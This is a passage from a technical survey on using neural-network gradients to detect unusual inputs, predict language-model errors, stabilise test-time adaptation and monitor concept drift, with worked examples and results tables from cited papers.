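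The winning score is a gradient with respect to activations, not parameters. Suppose the last layer multiplies its input activations *h* by a weight matrix *W*, and *δ* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is *δh*ᵀ, which an optimizer would use to change *W*. The gradient for the activations is *W*ᵀ*δ*. Backpropagation computes it on the way to the earlier layers, but no optimizer applies it, because the network computes new activations for every input. An engineer who monitored only parameter updates would therefore not see it.

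The gradient over all parameters is the closest match in the table to a real update. It reached 58.7%, and the advantage over the other two tasks shrinks to about one point. These results therefore support probes much more than they support monitoring a system as it learns.

In a simpler forecast, two predictions can have similar losses but very different gradients. If a model predicts a position with a normal distribution, its loss is *e*²/(2*σ*²) + log *σ* plus a constant, where *e* is the error and *σ* is the predicted standard deviation. The gradient with respect to the predicted position has size |*e*|/*σ*². Leaving out the constant, a confident forecast with *σ* = 1 m that misses by 2 m has a loss of 2.0 and a gradient of 2. A cautious forecast with *σ* = 4 m that misses by 4 m has almost the same loss, 1.9, but a gradient of only 0.25. A large gradient can therefore indicate misplaced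 confidence that the loss alone would not show.

### Collisions in a simulator

De Vita and colleagues also used the probe to warn of crashes in Highway, a driving simulator. They trained a driving policy for each of three tasks, then trained the forecaster on 10,000 collision-free episodes of the policy's driving. They tested the probe on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before impact.

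| Method | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 99.9% | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| Isolation forest | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |
| Forecasting gradient | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

Collisions gave larger gradients than safe driving. Every method did well in the merging scenario, but the gradient did much better than the others at the intersection. Computing it took about 3 milliseconds, fast enough to run alongside the driving policy.

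The comparison includes neither the forecasting loss nor a detector that reads the activations *h* directly, so it doesn't show how much of this success is due to the gradient. In De Vita and colleagues' plot for the roundabout, the activations from safe and collision episodes form well-separated clusters, so a detector that needs only the forward pass might also have done well.

### The reversal on Argoverse

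For a third test, De Vita and colleagues used Argoverse, another driving dataset. They removed one type of movement at a time from the training set and used the removed type as the OOD data. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for vehicles whose top speed was above the median, each at least eight points higher than the best alternative.

On this dataset, OOD inputs often had smaller gradients than ID inputs, the opposite of the results on Shifts and in the simulator. If most OOD inputs have smaller gradients, an alarm that flags large gradients scores below 50%. Some of the reported figures may therefore depend on treating small gradients as anomalous, but De Vita and colleagues do not state whether they flagged large or small ones.

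They tentatively suggest that the network may not have learned ordinary driving well enough to give it small gradients. Removing a whole type of movement takes away a large part of the training data, and the loss was still high when training ended. The results also varied more between repeated runs than on the other datasets, which fits this explanation. The cautious forecast in the example above suggests another possibility, which De Vita and colleagues did not test. If the decoder predicted wider uncertainty for movements it had never seen, the gradients for those movements could shrink even as the errors grew.

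De Vita and colleagues had expected shifted inputs to produce larger gradients, partly because they read GradNorm as showing this, but GradNorm depends on shifted inputs producing smaller gradients. Their own method used the same kind of loss and score on all three driving tests, yet the direction of the change in gradient size still varied. An engineer would have to check the direction on each trained network, using examples of the unusual inputs the alarm is meant to find.

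## Using the direction of the gradient as well as its size

A gradient has a direction as well as a size, and the direction depends on the signs and relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Several detectors compare an input's gradient with the directions that familiar inputs usually produce. The detectors described here are all probes on frozen networks.

### A short gradient in an unusual direction

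For the courier's formula, *w* × distance + *b*, the gradient's entry for *w* is the error times the distance, and its entry for *b* is the error itself. Suppose another firm uses the same formula for trips of 10 to 20 km. A 15 km trip that takes two minutes longer than predicted gives a gradient of (−30, −2). On a graph with the *w* entry on the horizontal axis and the *b* entry on the vertical axis, every ordinary gradient points nearly along the horizontal axis, because its *w* entry is 10 to 20 times its *b* entry.

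The firm then delivers a parcel to a building 100 m away, and the trip takes five minutes longer than predicted. The gradient is (−0.5, −5). Its norm is about 5, a sixth of the ordinary trip's norm of 30, so there is no spike. But it points almost along the vertical axis, which no ordinary gradient does.

A detector that uses only the gradient's direction can also miss unusual inputs that its size would reveal. The 30 km motorway trip gave a gradient of (2,250, 75), which is an enormous spike but lies even closer to the horizontal axis than the ordinary gradients do. A detector that measured only the angle from that axis would rate the motorway trip as the most normal of the three.

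The error multiplies both entries of the gradient equally, so in this formula the direction depends only on the distance, which the engineer could read from the input. Direction is more likely to be useful in a large network, where the engineer can't tell what is unusual from any single input number.

### Projecting a gradient onto familiar directions

Subspace methods extend this idea to millions of parameters, in four steps:

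1. Compute a gradient for each of many familiar inputs, and subtract the average gradient.
2. Find the directions along which these gradients vary most, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). Each direction *v*ₖ is a list of length 1, at right angles to the others. Together they span a subspace, such as a line or a plane within the space of all possible gradients.
3. Subtract the same average from a new input's gradient, and split the result, *g*, into a part inside the subspace and a remainder.
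4. Score the input by the remainder, or by its position inside the subspace.

The calculation for steps 3 and 4 is:

inside part = Σₖ (*g* · *v*ₖ) *v*ₖ

left-out share = ‖*g* − inside part‖₂ / ‖*g*‖₂

If the horizontal axis is the only main direction and the engineer skips the averaging, the left-out share is 7% for the 15 km trip, 99.5% for the delivery 100 m away and 3% for the motorway trip. Doubling a gradient doubles its coordinates *g* · *v*ₖ but leaves its left-out share unchanged, so a detector that uses the coordinates keeps some information about size.

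### An early version with 200 directions

Wu, Li and colleagues applied these steps to image classifiers in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Their loss is the energy score with its sign reversed, which needs no target label. They divide each entry of the gradient by its usual variation, much as one would using the Fisher information matrix. They then find the subspace either with PCA or by taking the average gradient of each class as one direction.

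For a network trained on CIFAR-10, 200 PCA directions left out only 8% of the gradient for new CIFAR-10 images but 87% for images of house numbers. With ten directions, one for each class, they left out about 62% even for CIFAR-10 images. The gradients for CIFAR-10 images occupied a tiny part of an 11-million-dimensional space, but a much larger part than the number of classes would suggest.

For detection, Wu and colleagues use the coordinates instead of the left-out share, giving them to existing detectors in place of the feature vector. OOD coordinates fell within the familiar range in the first ten or so directions, and the differences appeared in later ones. On CIFAR-10, a detector that measures distance to the nearest training examples had an FPR95 of 21.6% with gradient coordinates and 27.6% with features. The best of the other feature- and output-based detectors reached 21.7%, so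 the gradient brought almost no overall gain there.

The apparently stronger ImageNet result depends on one of the four OOD collections, the scenes in Places. With a ResNet-50, using gradient coordinates instead of features lowered the average FPR95 of ReAct, which caps unusually large values, from 30.7% to 23.0%. On Places, the gradient version had an FPR95 of exactly 0%. Without Places, the averages are 30.7% for gradients and 29.8% for features. None of the other three networks had an FPR95 near 0% on Places.

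Those three networks give better evidence for the method. On each of them, the average FPR95 of the best gradient-based detector was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than that of the best feature-based or output-based detector. The comparison is still not quite fair, because the gradient versions of ReAct and similar detectors include an additional linear classifier, trained on the coordinates with the true labels of training images. Some of the gain may come from this extra training.

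Finding 200 PCA directions for the CIFAR-10 network took 14 hours on four graphics processors, while averaging the gradients by class took about 20 seconds. Scoring one image took about 0.7 seconds, nearly all of it for backpropagation. The projection took only 0.3 milliseconds, so a system that already had the gradient could add this step with little extra computation.

### Why a trained classifier's gradients are close to low-rank

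Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, give a theoretical reason to expect a few main directions. They start from the gradient of the network's output *f*(*x*), usually the sum of its logits, rather than the gradient of a loss. For any two inputs, they multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

If *K* is large, a small step that raises the output for *x* also raises it for *x*′. The table of *K* values for all pairs of inputs is the empirical neural tangent kernel. As a classifier trains, these values tend to become large for pairs from the same class and small for pairs from different classes, a pattern called alignment.

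Suppose the supermarket scale has 100 training pictures each of aubergines, bananas and oranges. Its table has 300 rows and 300 columns, with three blocks of large values after alignment. If all the values within each block were equal, all pictures of the same item would have the same gradient. The 300 gradients would then span at most three independent directions, or two after subtracting the average. The number of independent directions is the rank, so the gradients would be low-rank. In practice the values within a block differ, so the gradients are only approximately low-rank.

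GradPCA uses this pattern to avoid running PCA on every training gradient. It computes one average gradient per class, finds the main directions of those averages, and keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the variation. It then flags a test input if too little of the input's gradient lies in the subspace those directions span.

Seleznova and colleagues prove that if familiar gradients lie entirely within a subspace, and the gradient changes continuously with the input, any input whose gradient lies partly outside that subspace must be OOD. The method can still miss OOD inputs, because their gradients can also lie inside the subspace. If familiar gradients span every direction, it can't detect any OOD inputs.

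With an approximate subspace the guarantee is weaker. Let λ be the average squared size of familiar gradients along the weakest of the true main directions, and let ε be the largest error in the estimated matrix from which PCA finds those directions. An input is certain to be OOD if:

(share inside the subspace)² < 1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

The right-hand side is 0.5 when ε is a fifth of λ and falls to zero when ε reaches a third of λ, at which point no input can meet the condition. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, ten directions left out 62%, which suggests that the approximation can be rough, although they used a different gradient and rescaled it.

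The theory also assumes a well-trained classifier, since alignment develops during training. If the network keeps learning, its gradients change and the engineer has to recompute the subspace. Computing it took about 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 90 minutes for ImageNet on one graphics processor.

### GradPCA's results

For each of three datasets, Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA on two public networks, one pretrained on a larger image collection and one trained only on the dataset itself. The table compares GradPCA's average AUROC with that of a nearest-neighbour detector and that of the best competing method in each setting. Two of the competing methods are DICE, which removes small weights from the last layer before computing the energy, and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the class averages, allowing for the features' usual spread.

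| ID data | Earlier training on a larger collection | GradPCA | Nearest neighbours | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 96.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% (nearest neighbours) |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 92.9% | 94.1% | 97.1% (GAIA) |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 94.0% | 92.2% | 93.2% (DICE) |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 86.0% | 83.9% | 88.6% (GAIA) |
| ImageNet | Yes | 82.1% | 73.0% | 74.7% (Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet | No | 90.2% | 61.3% | 91.7% (DICE) |

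GradPCA came first in only two of the six settings, but it never did badly. Its mean AUROC was 90.2%, and the next highest was 83.9%, for nearest neighbours. Some of the other methods failed completely on some networks. ReAct, for instance, had an AUROC of 21% on one CIFAR-100 network. The other methods all used the same hyperparameters throughout, so tuning them for each network would probably narrow the gap.

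GradPCA's results are weaker evidence for gradients than its name suggests. The default version uses only the weights of the last layer, where the gradient of the summed logits with respect to the weight *W*ₖᵢ is the feature *h*ᵢ. Each gradient is therefore the feature vector repeated once per class, so default GradPCA amounts to PCA on features, and an engineer could get the same scores from the forward pass.

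Storing the features without repetition would also save memory. Seleznova and colleagues put the worst-case storage for ImageNet at 7.5 GB, but 1,000 lists of 2,048 features would take about 8 MB. Their implementation processed roughly 2,000 or more CIFAR images per second but only 100 to 130 ImageNet images, compared with more than 400 for detectors that use only the logits.

On CIFAR-10, using gradients from earlier layers raised the AUROC from 96.0% to 98.0% on the network with earlier training and from 92.9% to 96.4% on the other. These are the relevant results for judging whether gradients add information, and they are encouraging. But the nearest-neighbour detector still reached 99.0% on the first network using features alone, and the comparison does not include PCA on the activations of the same earlier layers.

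### Prototypes in GROOD

*GROOD* also uses the gradient's direction, but does not take the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. It represents each class by a prototype, the average feature vector of that class's training images. It also builds an artificial OOD prototype from the training images to use as a reference point. To do this, it blends each image's activations early in the network half and half with the prototype of the second most likely class, passes the blends through the remaining layers, and averages the resulting features.

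For an input with feature vector *h*, the distances to all the prototypes determine a set of probabilities, with closer prototypes getting higher ones. If *q* is the OOD prototype and *p*ₒₒ𝒹 its probability, the gradient of the loss for any familiar class with respect to the position of *q* is:

gradient = *p*ₒₒ𝒹 × (*h* − *q*) / ‖*h* − *q*‖₂

The fraction has length 1, so it contributes only a direction. Suppose two inputs both have an OOD probability of 0.3 but lie on opposite sides of *q*. Their gradients both have norm 0.3 but point in opposite directions, so they are 0.6 apart. GROOD scores an input by the distance from its gradient to the nearest gradient of a training image, so it can distinguish the two inputs if training images lie on only one side of *q*.

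Adding direction helped a little on CIFAR-10. The norm alone had an AUROC of 89.4% on near-OOD images and 92.4% on far-OOD images, while the full method reached 91.2% and 93.8%. On ImageNet, the full method reached 78.9% and 94.8%. These scores were competitive with those of the other detectors in the paper's comparison, but SCALE, which needs no gradients, scored higher on both in Wang and Xiao's later test.

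GROOD's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose to 91.0% when its OOD prototype came from 100 images of the same OOD collection used in the test, but in deployment nobody knows in advance what the unusual inputs will look like. Because the gradient has a closed formula, GROOD needs no backpropagation, and all its information comes from the features. The method therefore shows that a gradient can lead to a useful way to compare features, but not that backpropagation reveals something new.

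### How quickly the gradient changes

In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. They used the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the rates at which each gradient entry changes with its own parameter. For an ImageNet classifier, the trace was 1.7 times as large on near-OOD images as on familiar ones, and 2.3 times as large on far-OOD images.

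Curvature over all the parameters is expensive to compute, so their detector, FOLD, uses curvature with respect to the features. It first shrinks large feature vectors by dividing *h* by ‖*h*‖ to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1. If *w*ₖ is the last layer's row of weights for class *k*, the score works out as:

score = Σₖ *p*ₖ‖*w*ₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ‖²

The score is zero when the prediction is completely certain and large when the probability is split between classes with very different weights. If the weight rows all had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the score would equal Σₖ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ), the output term of Igoe and colleagues' ExGrad.

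FOLD takes about as long as an ordinary forward pass. Its average AUROC across four datasets was 87.2%, compared with 86.2% for nearest neighbours. The best α was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.2 on ImageNet. When Park and colleagues chose α automatically from familiar data alone, the average fell to 86.2%, the same as nearest neighbours.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* compares gradient directions at neighbouring points. Around a familiar input, the directions that would raise the predicted class's score stay fairly consistent, but around an out-of-distribution (OOD) input they conflict. The method suppresses the feature coordinates that give OOD inputs misplaced confidence, and it largely preserves the classification of familiar inputs.

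### Wrong answers from language models

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses gradient directions to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. This is a different task from detecting unusual inputs, because a model may correctly answer a question unlike anything in its training data, and may get a familiar question wrong by repeating a common misconception.

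Grad Detect appends a fixed probe response, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", to the question and computes the loss on that response rather than on the model's own answer. The loss measures how improbable the response is under the model. Backpropagation then gives a gradient for one set of weights in each layer. Because the response is always the same, differences between gradients come from the questions.

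The method needs labelled examples to interpret these gradients. Kamat and colleagues had each model answer questions with known answers, and used another language model to label each response as correct, incorrect or not an answer. They averaged the gradients in each group to make a reference for that group. For a new question, the method computes the cosine similarity between the question's gradient and each reference in every layer, and a small trained network turns these similarities into a prediction.

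Grad Detect was tested on eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 81% and 86%. Semantic entropy, which generates ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 74% to 81%. A classifier trained on the last layer's activations reached 69% to 77%, but Grad Detect used information from every layer, so the comparison does not show that gradients are better than activations.

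Much of the useful signal is probably present in many layers at once. Kamat and colleagues say that the last five layers hold over 97% of the signal, but in their own tests the first five layers alone kept 96% to 97% of the full accuracy.

It is unclear how long the method takes to run. In one table, Kamat and colleagues list 92 milliseconds per question for a model with 3 billion parameters, about twice the time of an ordinary forward pass. Elsewhere they report two to four hours for 1,000 samples, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds each.

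Accuracy was similar on four question sets, covering general knowledge, science, obscure facts and common misconceptions. But the reference and training examples were two halves of the same labelled data, so these results do not show that references from trivia questions would work on, say, legal ones. An engineer would need to test that before relying on the method for unfamiliar questions.

Grad Detect discards gradient size. Kamat and colleagues chose cosine similarity because size varies with text length and vocabulary. An alarm for gradient spikes in a language model would have to allow for the same variation, or it might flag a text merely for its length.

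Unusual inputs are also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) notes that OOD researchers typically train a small model on one dataset and test it on another, so it is clear which inputs are unfamiliar. Large language models are trained on too much text for the distinction to be this clear, but if a model has been fine-tuned, the fine-tuning data can serve as the familiar set. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a detector that compares the likelihood of a text under a fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the original. Fine-tuning should raise the likelihood of text that resembles the fine-tuning data more than that of other text, and the comparison needs only two forward passes.

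## From the gradient to the parameter update

A system that keeps learning after deployment normally averages gradients over a batch, caps the result and passes it to an optimizer. Each of these steps can hide the effect of an unusual input, so the input's own gradient is a better indicator than the size of the update.

### Averaging over a batch

Suppose a system updates on batches of 64 inputs whose gradients all have an L2 norm of 1 and point in unrelated directions, nearly at right angles to one another. Most of their contributions don't reinforce each other, and the average has a norm of √64/64, or 0.125. If one of the 64 gradients has norm *k* instead:

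norm of the average = √(63 + *k*²) / 64

A gradient of norm 20 raises the average to about 0.34, which is 2.7 times its usual value. A gradient of norm 5 raises it only to about 0.15, and ordinary variation between batches could easily hide that increase. In a batch of 1,024, even the gradient of norm 20 raises the average by only 18%.

Averaging weakens a change that affects every input much less than one that affects a single input. Suppose the 64 gradients still have norm 1, but a closed bridge gives each of them a component of 0.5 in the same direction. Those components don't cancel, so the norm of the average rises to 0.51, which is higher than it was with the single gradient of norm 20. The norm of a batch gradient therefore works better for detecting concept drift than for detecting one strange input.

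### Clipping

Clipping by norm multiplies the whole gradient by cap/norm whenever the norm exceeds the cap. With a cap of 0.2, the average gradient of the batch containing the gradient of norm 20 shrinks from norm 0.34 to 0.2. If that one gradient had norm 200, the average would have norm 3.1, and clipping it to 0.2 would also cut the contribution of the 63 ordinary inputs by 94%. Clipping by value caps each entry separately, which can change the gradient's direction too.

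Clipping limits the gradient norm, which is the quantity an alarm would monitor. The software has to compute the norm before clipping, so an engineer can log the unclipped value with almost no extra work. That value still describes the whole batch rather than an individual input.

### Adam

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced a widely used optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient *g* and one of the squared gradient. With the default decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, each step works as follows:

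*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

step = learning rate × *m* / √*v*

(This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and a correction that matters only early in training.) The average *m* is a form of momentum, because it carries part of the earlier gradients into the current step.

Suppose a parameter's gradients have averaged zero with a mean square of 1, so that *m* = 0 and *v* = 1. A gradient of size *k* then moves the parameter by about:

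0.1*k* / √(1 + 0.001*k*²) learning rates

The step is 0.1 at *k* = 1, 1.7 at *k* = 20 and 3.0 at *k* = 100. It never exceeds 3.2, however large *k* becomes. Kingma and Ba derive this limit and note that steps come close to it only in extreme cases, such as a parameter whose gradient was zero at every earlier step. In more common cases, the maximum step is roughly the learning rate.

Momentum also spreads the effect over time. If later gradients average zero, the gradient of size 20 eventually moves the parameter by about 17 learning rates, but only a tenth of that movement happens when the input arrives. A large gradient raises *v*, which shrinks later steps. After a gradient of size 100, *v* is about 11, and half of the increase remains almost 700 steps later. A second gradient of size 100, arriving 50 steps after the first, moves the parameter by 2.2 learning rates instead of 3.0.

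The next table combines the effects for a batch of 64. It assumes that ordinary gradients are unrelated from one step to the next and that the unusual gradient is spread evenly over the parameters. All figures are multiples of the normal size, and the last column uses the cap of 0.2.

| Unusual input's gradient | Batch average | Adam update | Adam update with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
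| 20 | 2.69 | 1.47 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 5.15 | 1.14 |

Adam has an advantage over the raw norm because it scales each parameter's gradient by that gradient's usual size. Kingma and Ba compare *v*, which tracks this size, to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. But the same scaling hides gradual changes. If drift doubles every gradient, the updates grow at first and then return to their usual size as *v* increases.

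Some optimizers discard the size of the gradient. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) uses sign gradient descent as a simple stand-in for Adam. Sign gradient descent moves every parameter by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that Adam also behaves this way on its first step, because *m*/√*v* then equals the gradient divided by its absolute value. If a system restarted Adam before every update, the size of the updates would reveal almost nothing about the inputs.

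### Reading gradients one input at a time

An engineer looking for single unusual inputs should therefore measure gradients before batching, clipping and scaling, but training software normally produces only the combined gradient. In *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, Goodfellow (2015) noted that most software of the time could not compute gradients for individual examples, and described an efficient way to obtain the gradient norm for every example in a batch.

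The L2 norm of the weight gradient takes little compute for a fully connected layer that receives one list of activations per input, such as a classifier's last layer. It equals the norm of those activations times the norm of the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Backpropagation already produces the activations and the output gradient, so there is no need to build the full weight gradient. For text, the weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the example, so its norm depends on how the tokens' contributions overlap and takes more compute.

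A detector that uses a gradient's direction needs more than its norm. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so 64 separate gradients contain over a billion numbers and take up more than 4 GB at four bytes each. *ZEMA* (2026), which examines the overhead of tracking how much gradients vary between examples, describes two other sources of overhead. The hardware has to stop at the boundary of each example, so it can no longer combine all the tokens of a batch in one large multiplication. And when training runs on several machines, the step that pools their gradients removes the differences between examples, so the machines have to exchange extra information. A monitor that records only norms avoids most of the extra memory use and communication, because it keeps one number per input and layer.

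### Surprise as something to store

Google's *Titans* memory module already acts on gradients while in use. Behrouz and colleagues describe its measure of surprise as the gradient "with respect to the input", but their formulas use the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. For each token, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the memory learns to produce the value from the key:

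loss = ‖memory(key) − value‖²

change = *η* × previous change − *θ* × gradient

new weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + change

This is a real parameter update, and it doesn't depend on a batch of other users' inputs. But the network sets the momentum *η*, the step size *θ* and the forgetting rate *α* for each token, so it can learn to take a small step on a surprising token. Even here, the size of the update may not reflect how surprising the token was.

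*ATLAS*, the successor to *Titans*, measures surprise over a window of tokens instead of a single token. Its optimizer, Muon, pushes the combined gradient towards a matrix of fixed size with a similar orientation, so a more surprising passage changes the direction of the update more than its size.

Google did not release code for *Titans*, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version in *Titans Revisited*. The memory raised the mean reciprocal rank on film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.44. This measure is higher when the correct film appears nearer the top of the list. An established model, BERT4Rec, did slightly better at 0.45, partly because *Titans* loses accuracy by splitting its input into chunks.

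Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory's weights. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly fell. They conclude that memory updates alone are not enough for meaningful learning at test time. Their language models were small and predicted only about 5% of hidden words correctly, so the result is weak evidence about Google's larger versions.

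In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) reversed the sign of the memory's gradient in two related designs, LaCT and ViTTT, so that each update made the memory's loss worse, and retrained the models. Performance barely changed, and LaCT's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, even improved from 16.43 to 16.19. Liu and colleagues argue that the updates mix information from earlier tokens, and that the models don't really memorise anything.

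They expect the argument to extend to *Titans* and *ATLAS* but did not test either. One relevant difference is the loss. LaCT's loss is minus the dot product of the memory's output and the value, so its gradient with respect to the output is minus the value, however well the memory already predicts the value. *Titans* uses squared error, whose gradient shrinks as predictions improve, so "surprise" is a more reasonable name for that gradient.

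### Outliers as noise to ignore

In online forecasting, some of the same inputs are a nuisance. If a forecaster updates on every new observation, a single outlier can make its predictions worse until ordinary data correct it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Online Time Series Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduce this damage by multiplying the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1 before the update.

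Their method judges an observation by its prediction error, not by its gradient norm. It fits a normal distribution to recent errors and marks an observation as suspicious if its error falls in the highest or lowest 5%. The weight for a suspicious observation is:

weight = 0.8 × *e*^(−*d*) + 0.2 × *s*

Here *s* is the share of the previous 20 observations that were suspicious, and *d* measures how sharply suspicious values jump compared with normal ones. If *d* is below 5, the method replaces *e*^(−*d*) with 1. If a courier types 240 minutes instead of 24, the weight is close to zero because the jump is isolated. If a bridge closes and trips keep taking about 40 minutes, the weight is 0.9 once half of the recent observations are suspicious and the values have settled, so the model learns the new pattern.

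Guo and colleagues compared this with plain updating and with skipping suspicious observations. Their weighting reduced the prediction error by 11% to 13% on all three datasets. Skipping reduced it on one dataset but raised it by 19% and 37% on the other two, probably because it also discarded the observations that followed a real change. An alarm has the same problem, because the gradient of the first 40-minute trip can't by itself show whether the trip is a one-off or the start of a new pattern.

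### Large gradients and collapse in test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier on unlabelled images during use, usually to help it handle a change such as fog or a noisy camera. A common loss is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Reducing it makes the classifier more confident.

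Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recorded the gradient norm during real updates of this kind, using ImageNet photographs with added noise. Under severe noise, the norm suddenly jumped and then fell almost to zero, while the classifier began to assign every image to the same class. Under moderate noise, the classifier worked well and the norm stayed in a stable range.

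This is one of the few recordings of gradient spikes in a network that was learning during use, but it only weakly supports using spikes as an alarm for unusual inputs. All the images in both runs were corrupted, yet the gradient norm spiked in only one. The spike marked the start of the model's collapse more clearly than the arrival of unusual images. After the spike, an alarm for large gradients would not have gone off, even though the classifier was useless.

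Niu and colleagues concluded that some noisy images with large gradients helped cause the collapse. They considered removing such images by gradient norm, but decided that the norm's scale varied too much between models and types of corruption for one threshold to work. Clipping gradients had a similar problem. On a vision transformer, capping the norm at 1.0 did not prevent collapse, while capping it at 0.1 prevented collapse but left the model barely better than without adaptation.

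Their method, SAR, drops images with high entropy instead. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the maximum entropy is ln 1,000, about 6.9, and SAR ignores any image above 40% of that. Entropy is only a rough substitute for gradient size. The gradient of the entropy with respect to a logit is:

−*p*ₖ(log *p*ₖ + entropy)

The gradient of the entropy is zero when the prediction is certain and when every class has the same probability. If the supermarket scale gave a glove a probability of one third for each of its three classes, the entropy would be at its maximum and the gradient would be zero in every layer. SAR therefore drops some images with small gradients and keeps some with large ones. To limit the damage from the large gradients, it steers the parameters towards regions where a large step changes the loss only slightly. If the average entropy falls too low, it restores the original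 parameters.

Niu and colleagues tested these parts on 15 types of severe corruption, with images arriving one class at a time. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Plain entropy reduction | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| Dropping high-entropy images | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| Also seeking flat regions | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| Also restoring parameters | 37.0% | 58.2% |

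Dropping images clearly helped, but the experiment measured classification, so it doesn't show how well the dropped images matched any definition of unusual.

Later methods have mostly used signals other than gradient size, and *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several. DeYO chooses images by whether the prediction depends on an object's shape, and ReCAP also considers whether predictions are consistent among nearby points. TTA-Monitor tracks predictive performance and raises alerts when a model is at risk of collapse. The paper's own extension of SAR monitors the model's features, because a bias towards particular classes grew quickly in them early in adaptation under severe corruption.

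### Why a repeated anomaly fades

When a network learns from an input, it normally reduces its error on that input, and the next gradient is smaller. The courier's model shows how fast this happens. Its gradient for a trip of *x* km is the error multiplied by (*x*, 1), so one plain gradient step on the trip changes the error to:

new error = old error × (1 − learning rate × (*x*² + 1))

For the 30 km motorway trip, *x*² + 1 is 901. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each repetition reduces the error and the gradient by about 9%. After 25 such trips in a row, the gradient is less than a tenth of its original size. Ordinary trips in between would partly undo the change and slow the decline. Batching also slows it, because if each batch of 64 contains one motorway trip, that trip has a weight of only 1/64 in the average gradient. The same decline then takes about 1,600 batches.

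For the gradient to fade, the step must also be small enough. With the original learning rate of 0.01, the factor in brackets is about −8, so a second motorway trip gives a gradient about eight times as large as the first. *Titans* processes tokens in chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk using the memory's weights from the start of that chunk, so a repeated token gives equally large gradients until the next chunk begins.

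A smaller gradient doesn't mean that the network has learned the right answer. In test-time adaptation, the gradient also disappears when the classifier becomes confidently wrong. The gradient can shrink for new inputs as well as repeated ones, because a step on one input also changes the output for inputs with similar gradients. If the supermarket scale learns from gloves, its first mitten may cause no spike.

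Whether this is a problem depends on why the input keeps returning. The alarm should stop if the courier firm has started a daily motorway service, but it should continue if a faulty sensor sends the same bad reading every hour. An engineer can keep detecting repeated inputs by storing a frozen copy of the network from launch and computing a probe gradient on it for every input. The hundredth glove then gets the same score as the first, but each input needs an extra forward and backward pass, and the alarm will keep flagging motorway trips long after they become routine.

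## Turning gradients into an alarm on a data stream

Averaging many gradients separates a lasting change from one-off errors better than looking at a single gradient, because random errors cancel while the effect of the change remains. This kind of alarm requires knowing what the average should be when nothing has changed.

*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2022) uses a statistical result that the average gradient should be zero. These are probe gradients on a fixed model, but they are computed with true labels.

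### Why score vectors average zero

For a model that predicts an outcome *y* from an input *x*, the score vector (the loss gradient with its sign reversed) is the gradient of log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to the true outcome. If the model's probabilities are correct, the average score at any input is:

Σᵧ *p*(*y*|*x*) ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*) = Σᵧ ∇*p*(*y*|*x*) = ∇Σᵧ *p*(*y*|*x*) = 0

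The first step works because the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*. The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't change their total.

Suppose a bank's model gives a certain kind of applicant a 10% chance of defaulting. The score for the model's logit is 0.9 if the applicant defaults and −0.1 otherwise. If 10% of these applicants do default, the average score is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. If a recession raises their default rate to 20%, the average becomes 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1. A lasting non-zero average therefore means the relation between input and outcome has changed, which is called concept drift.

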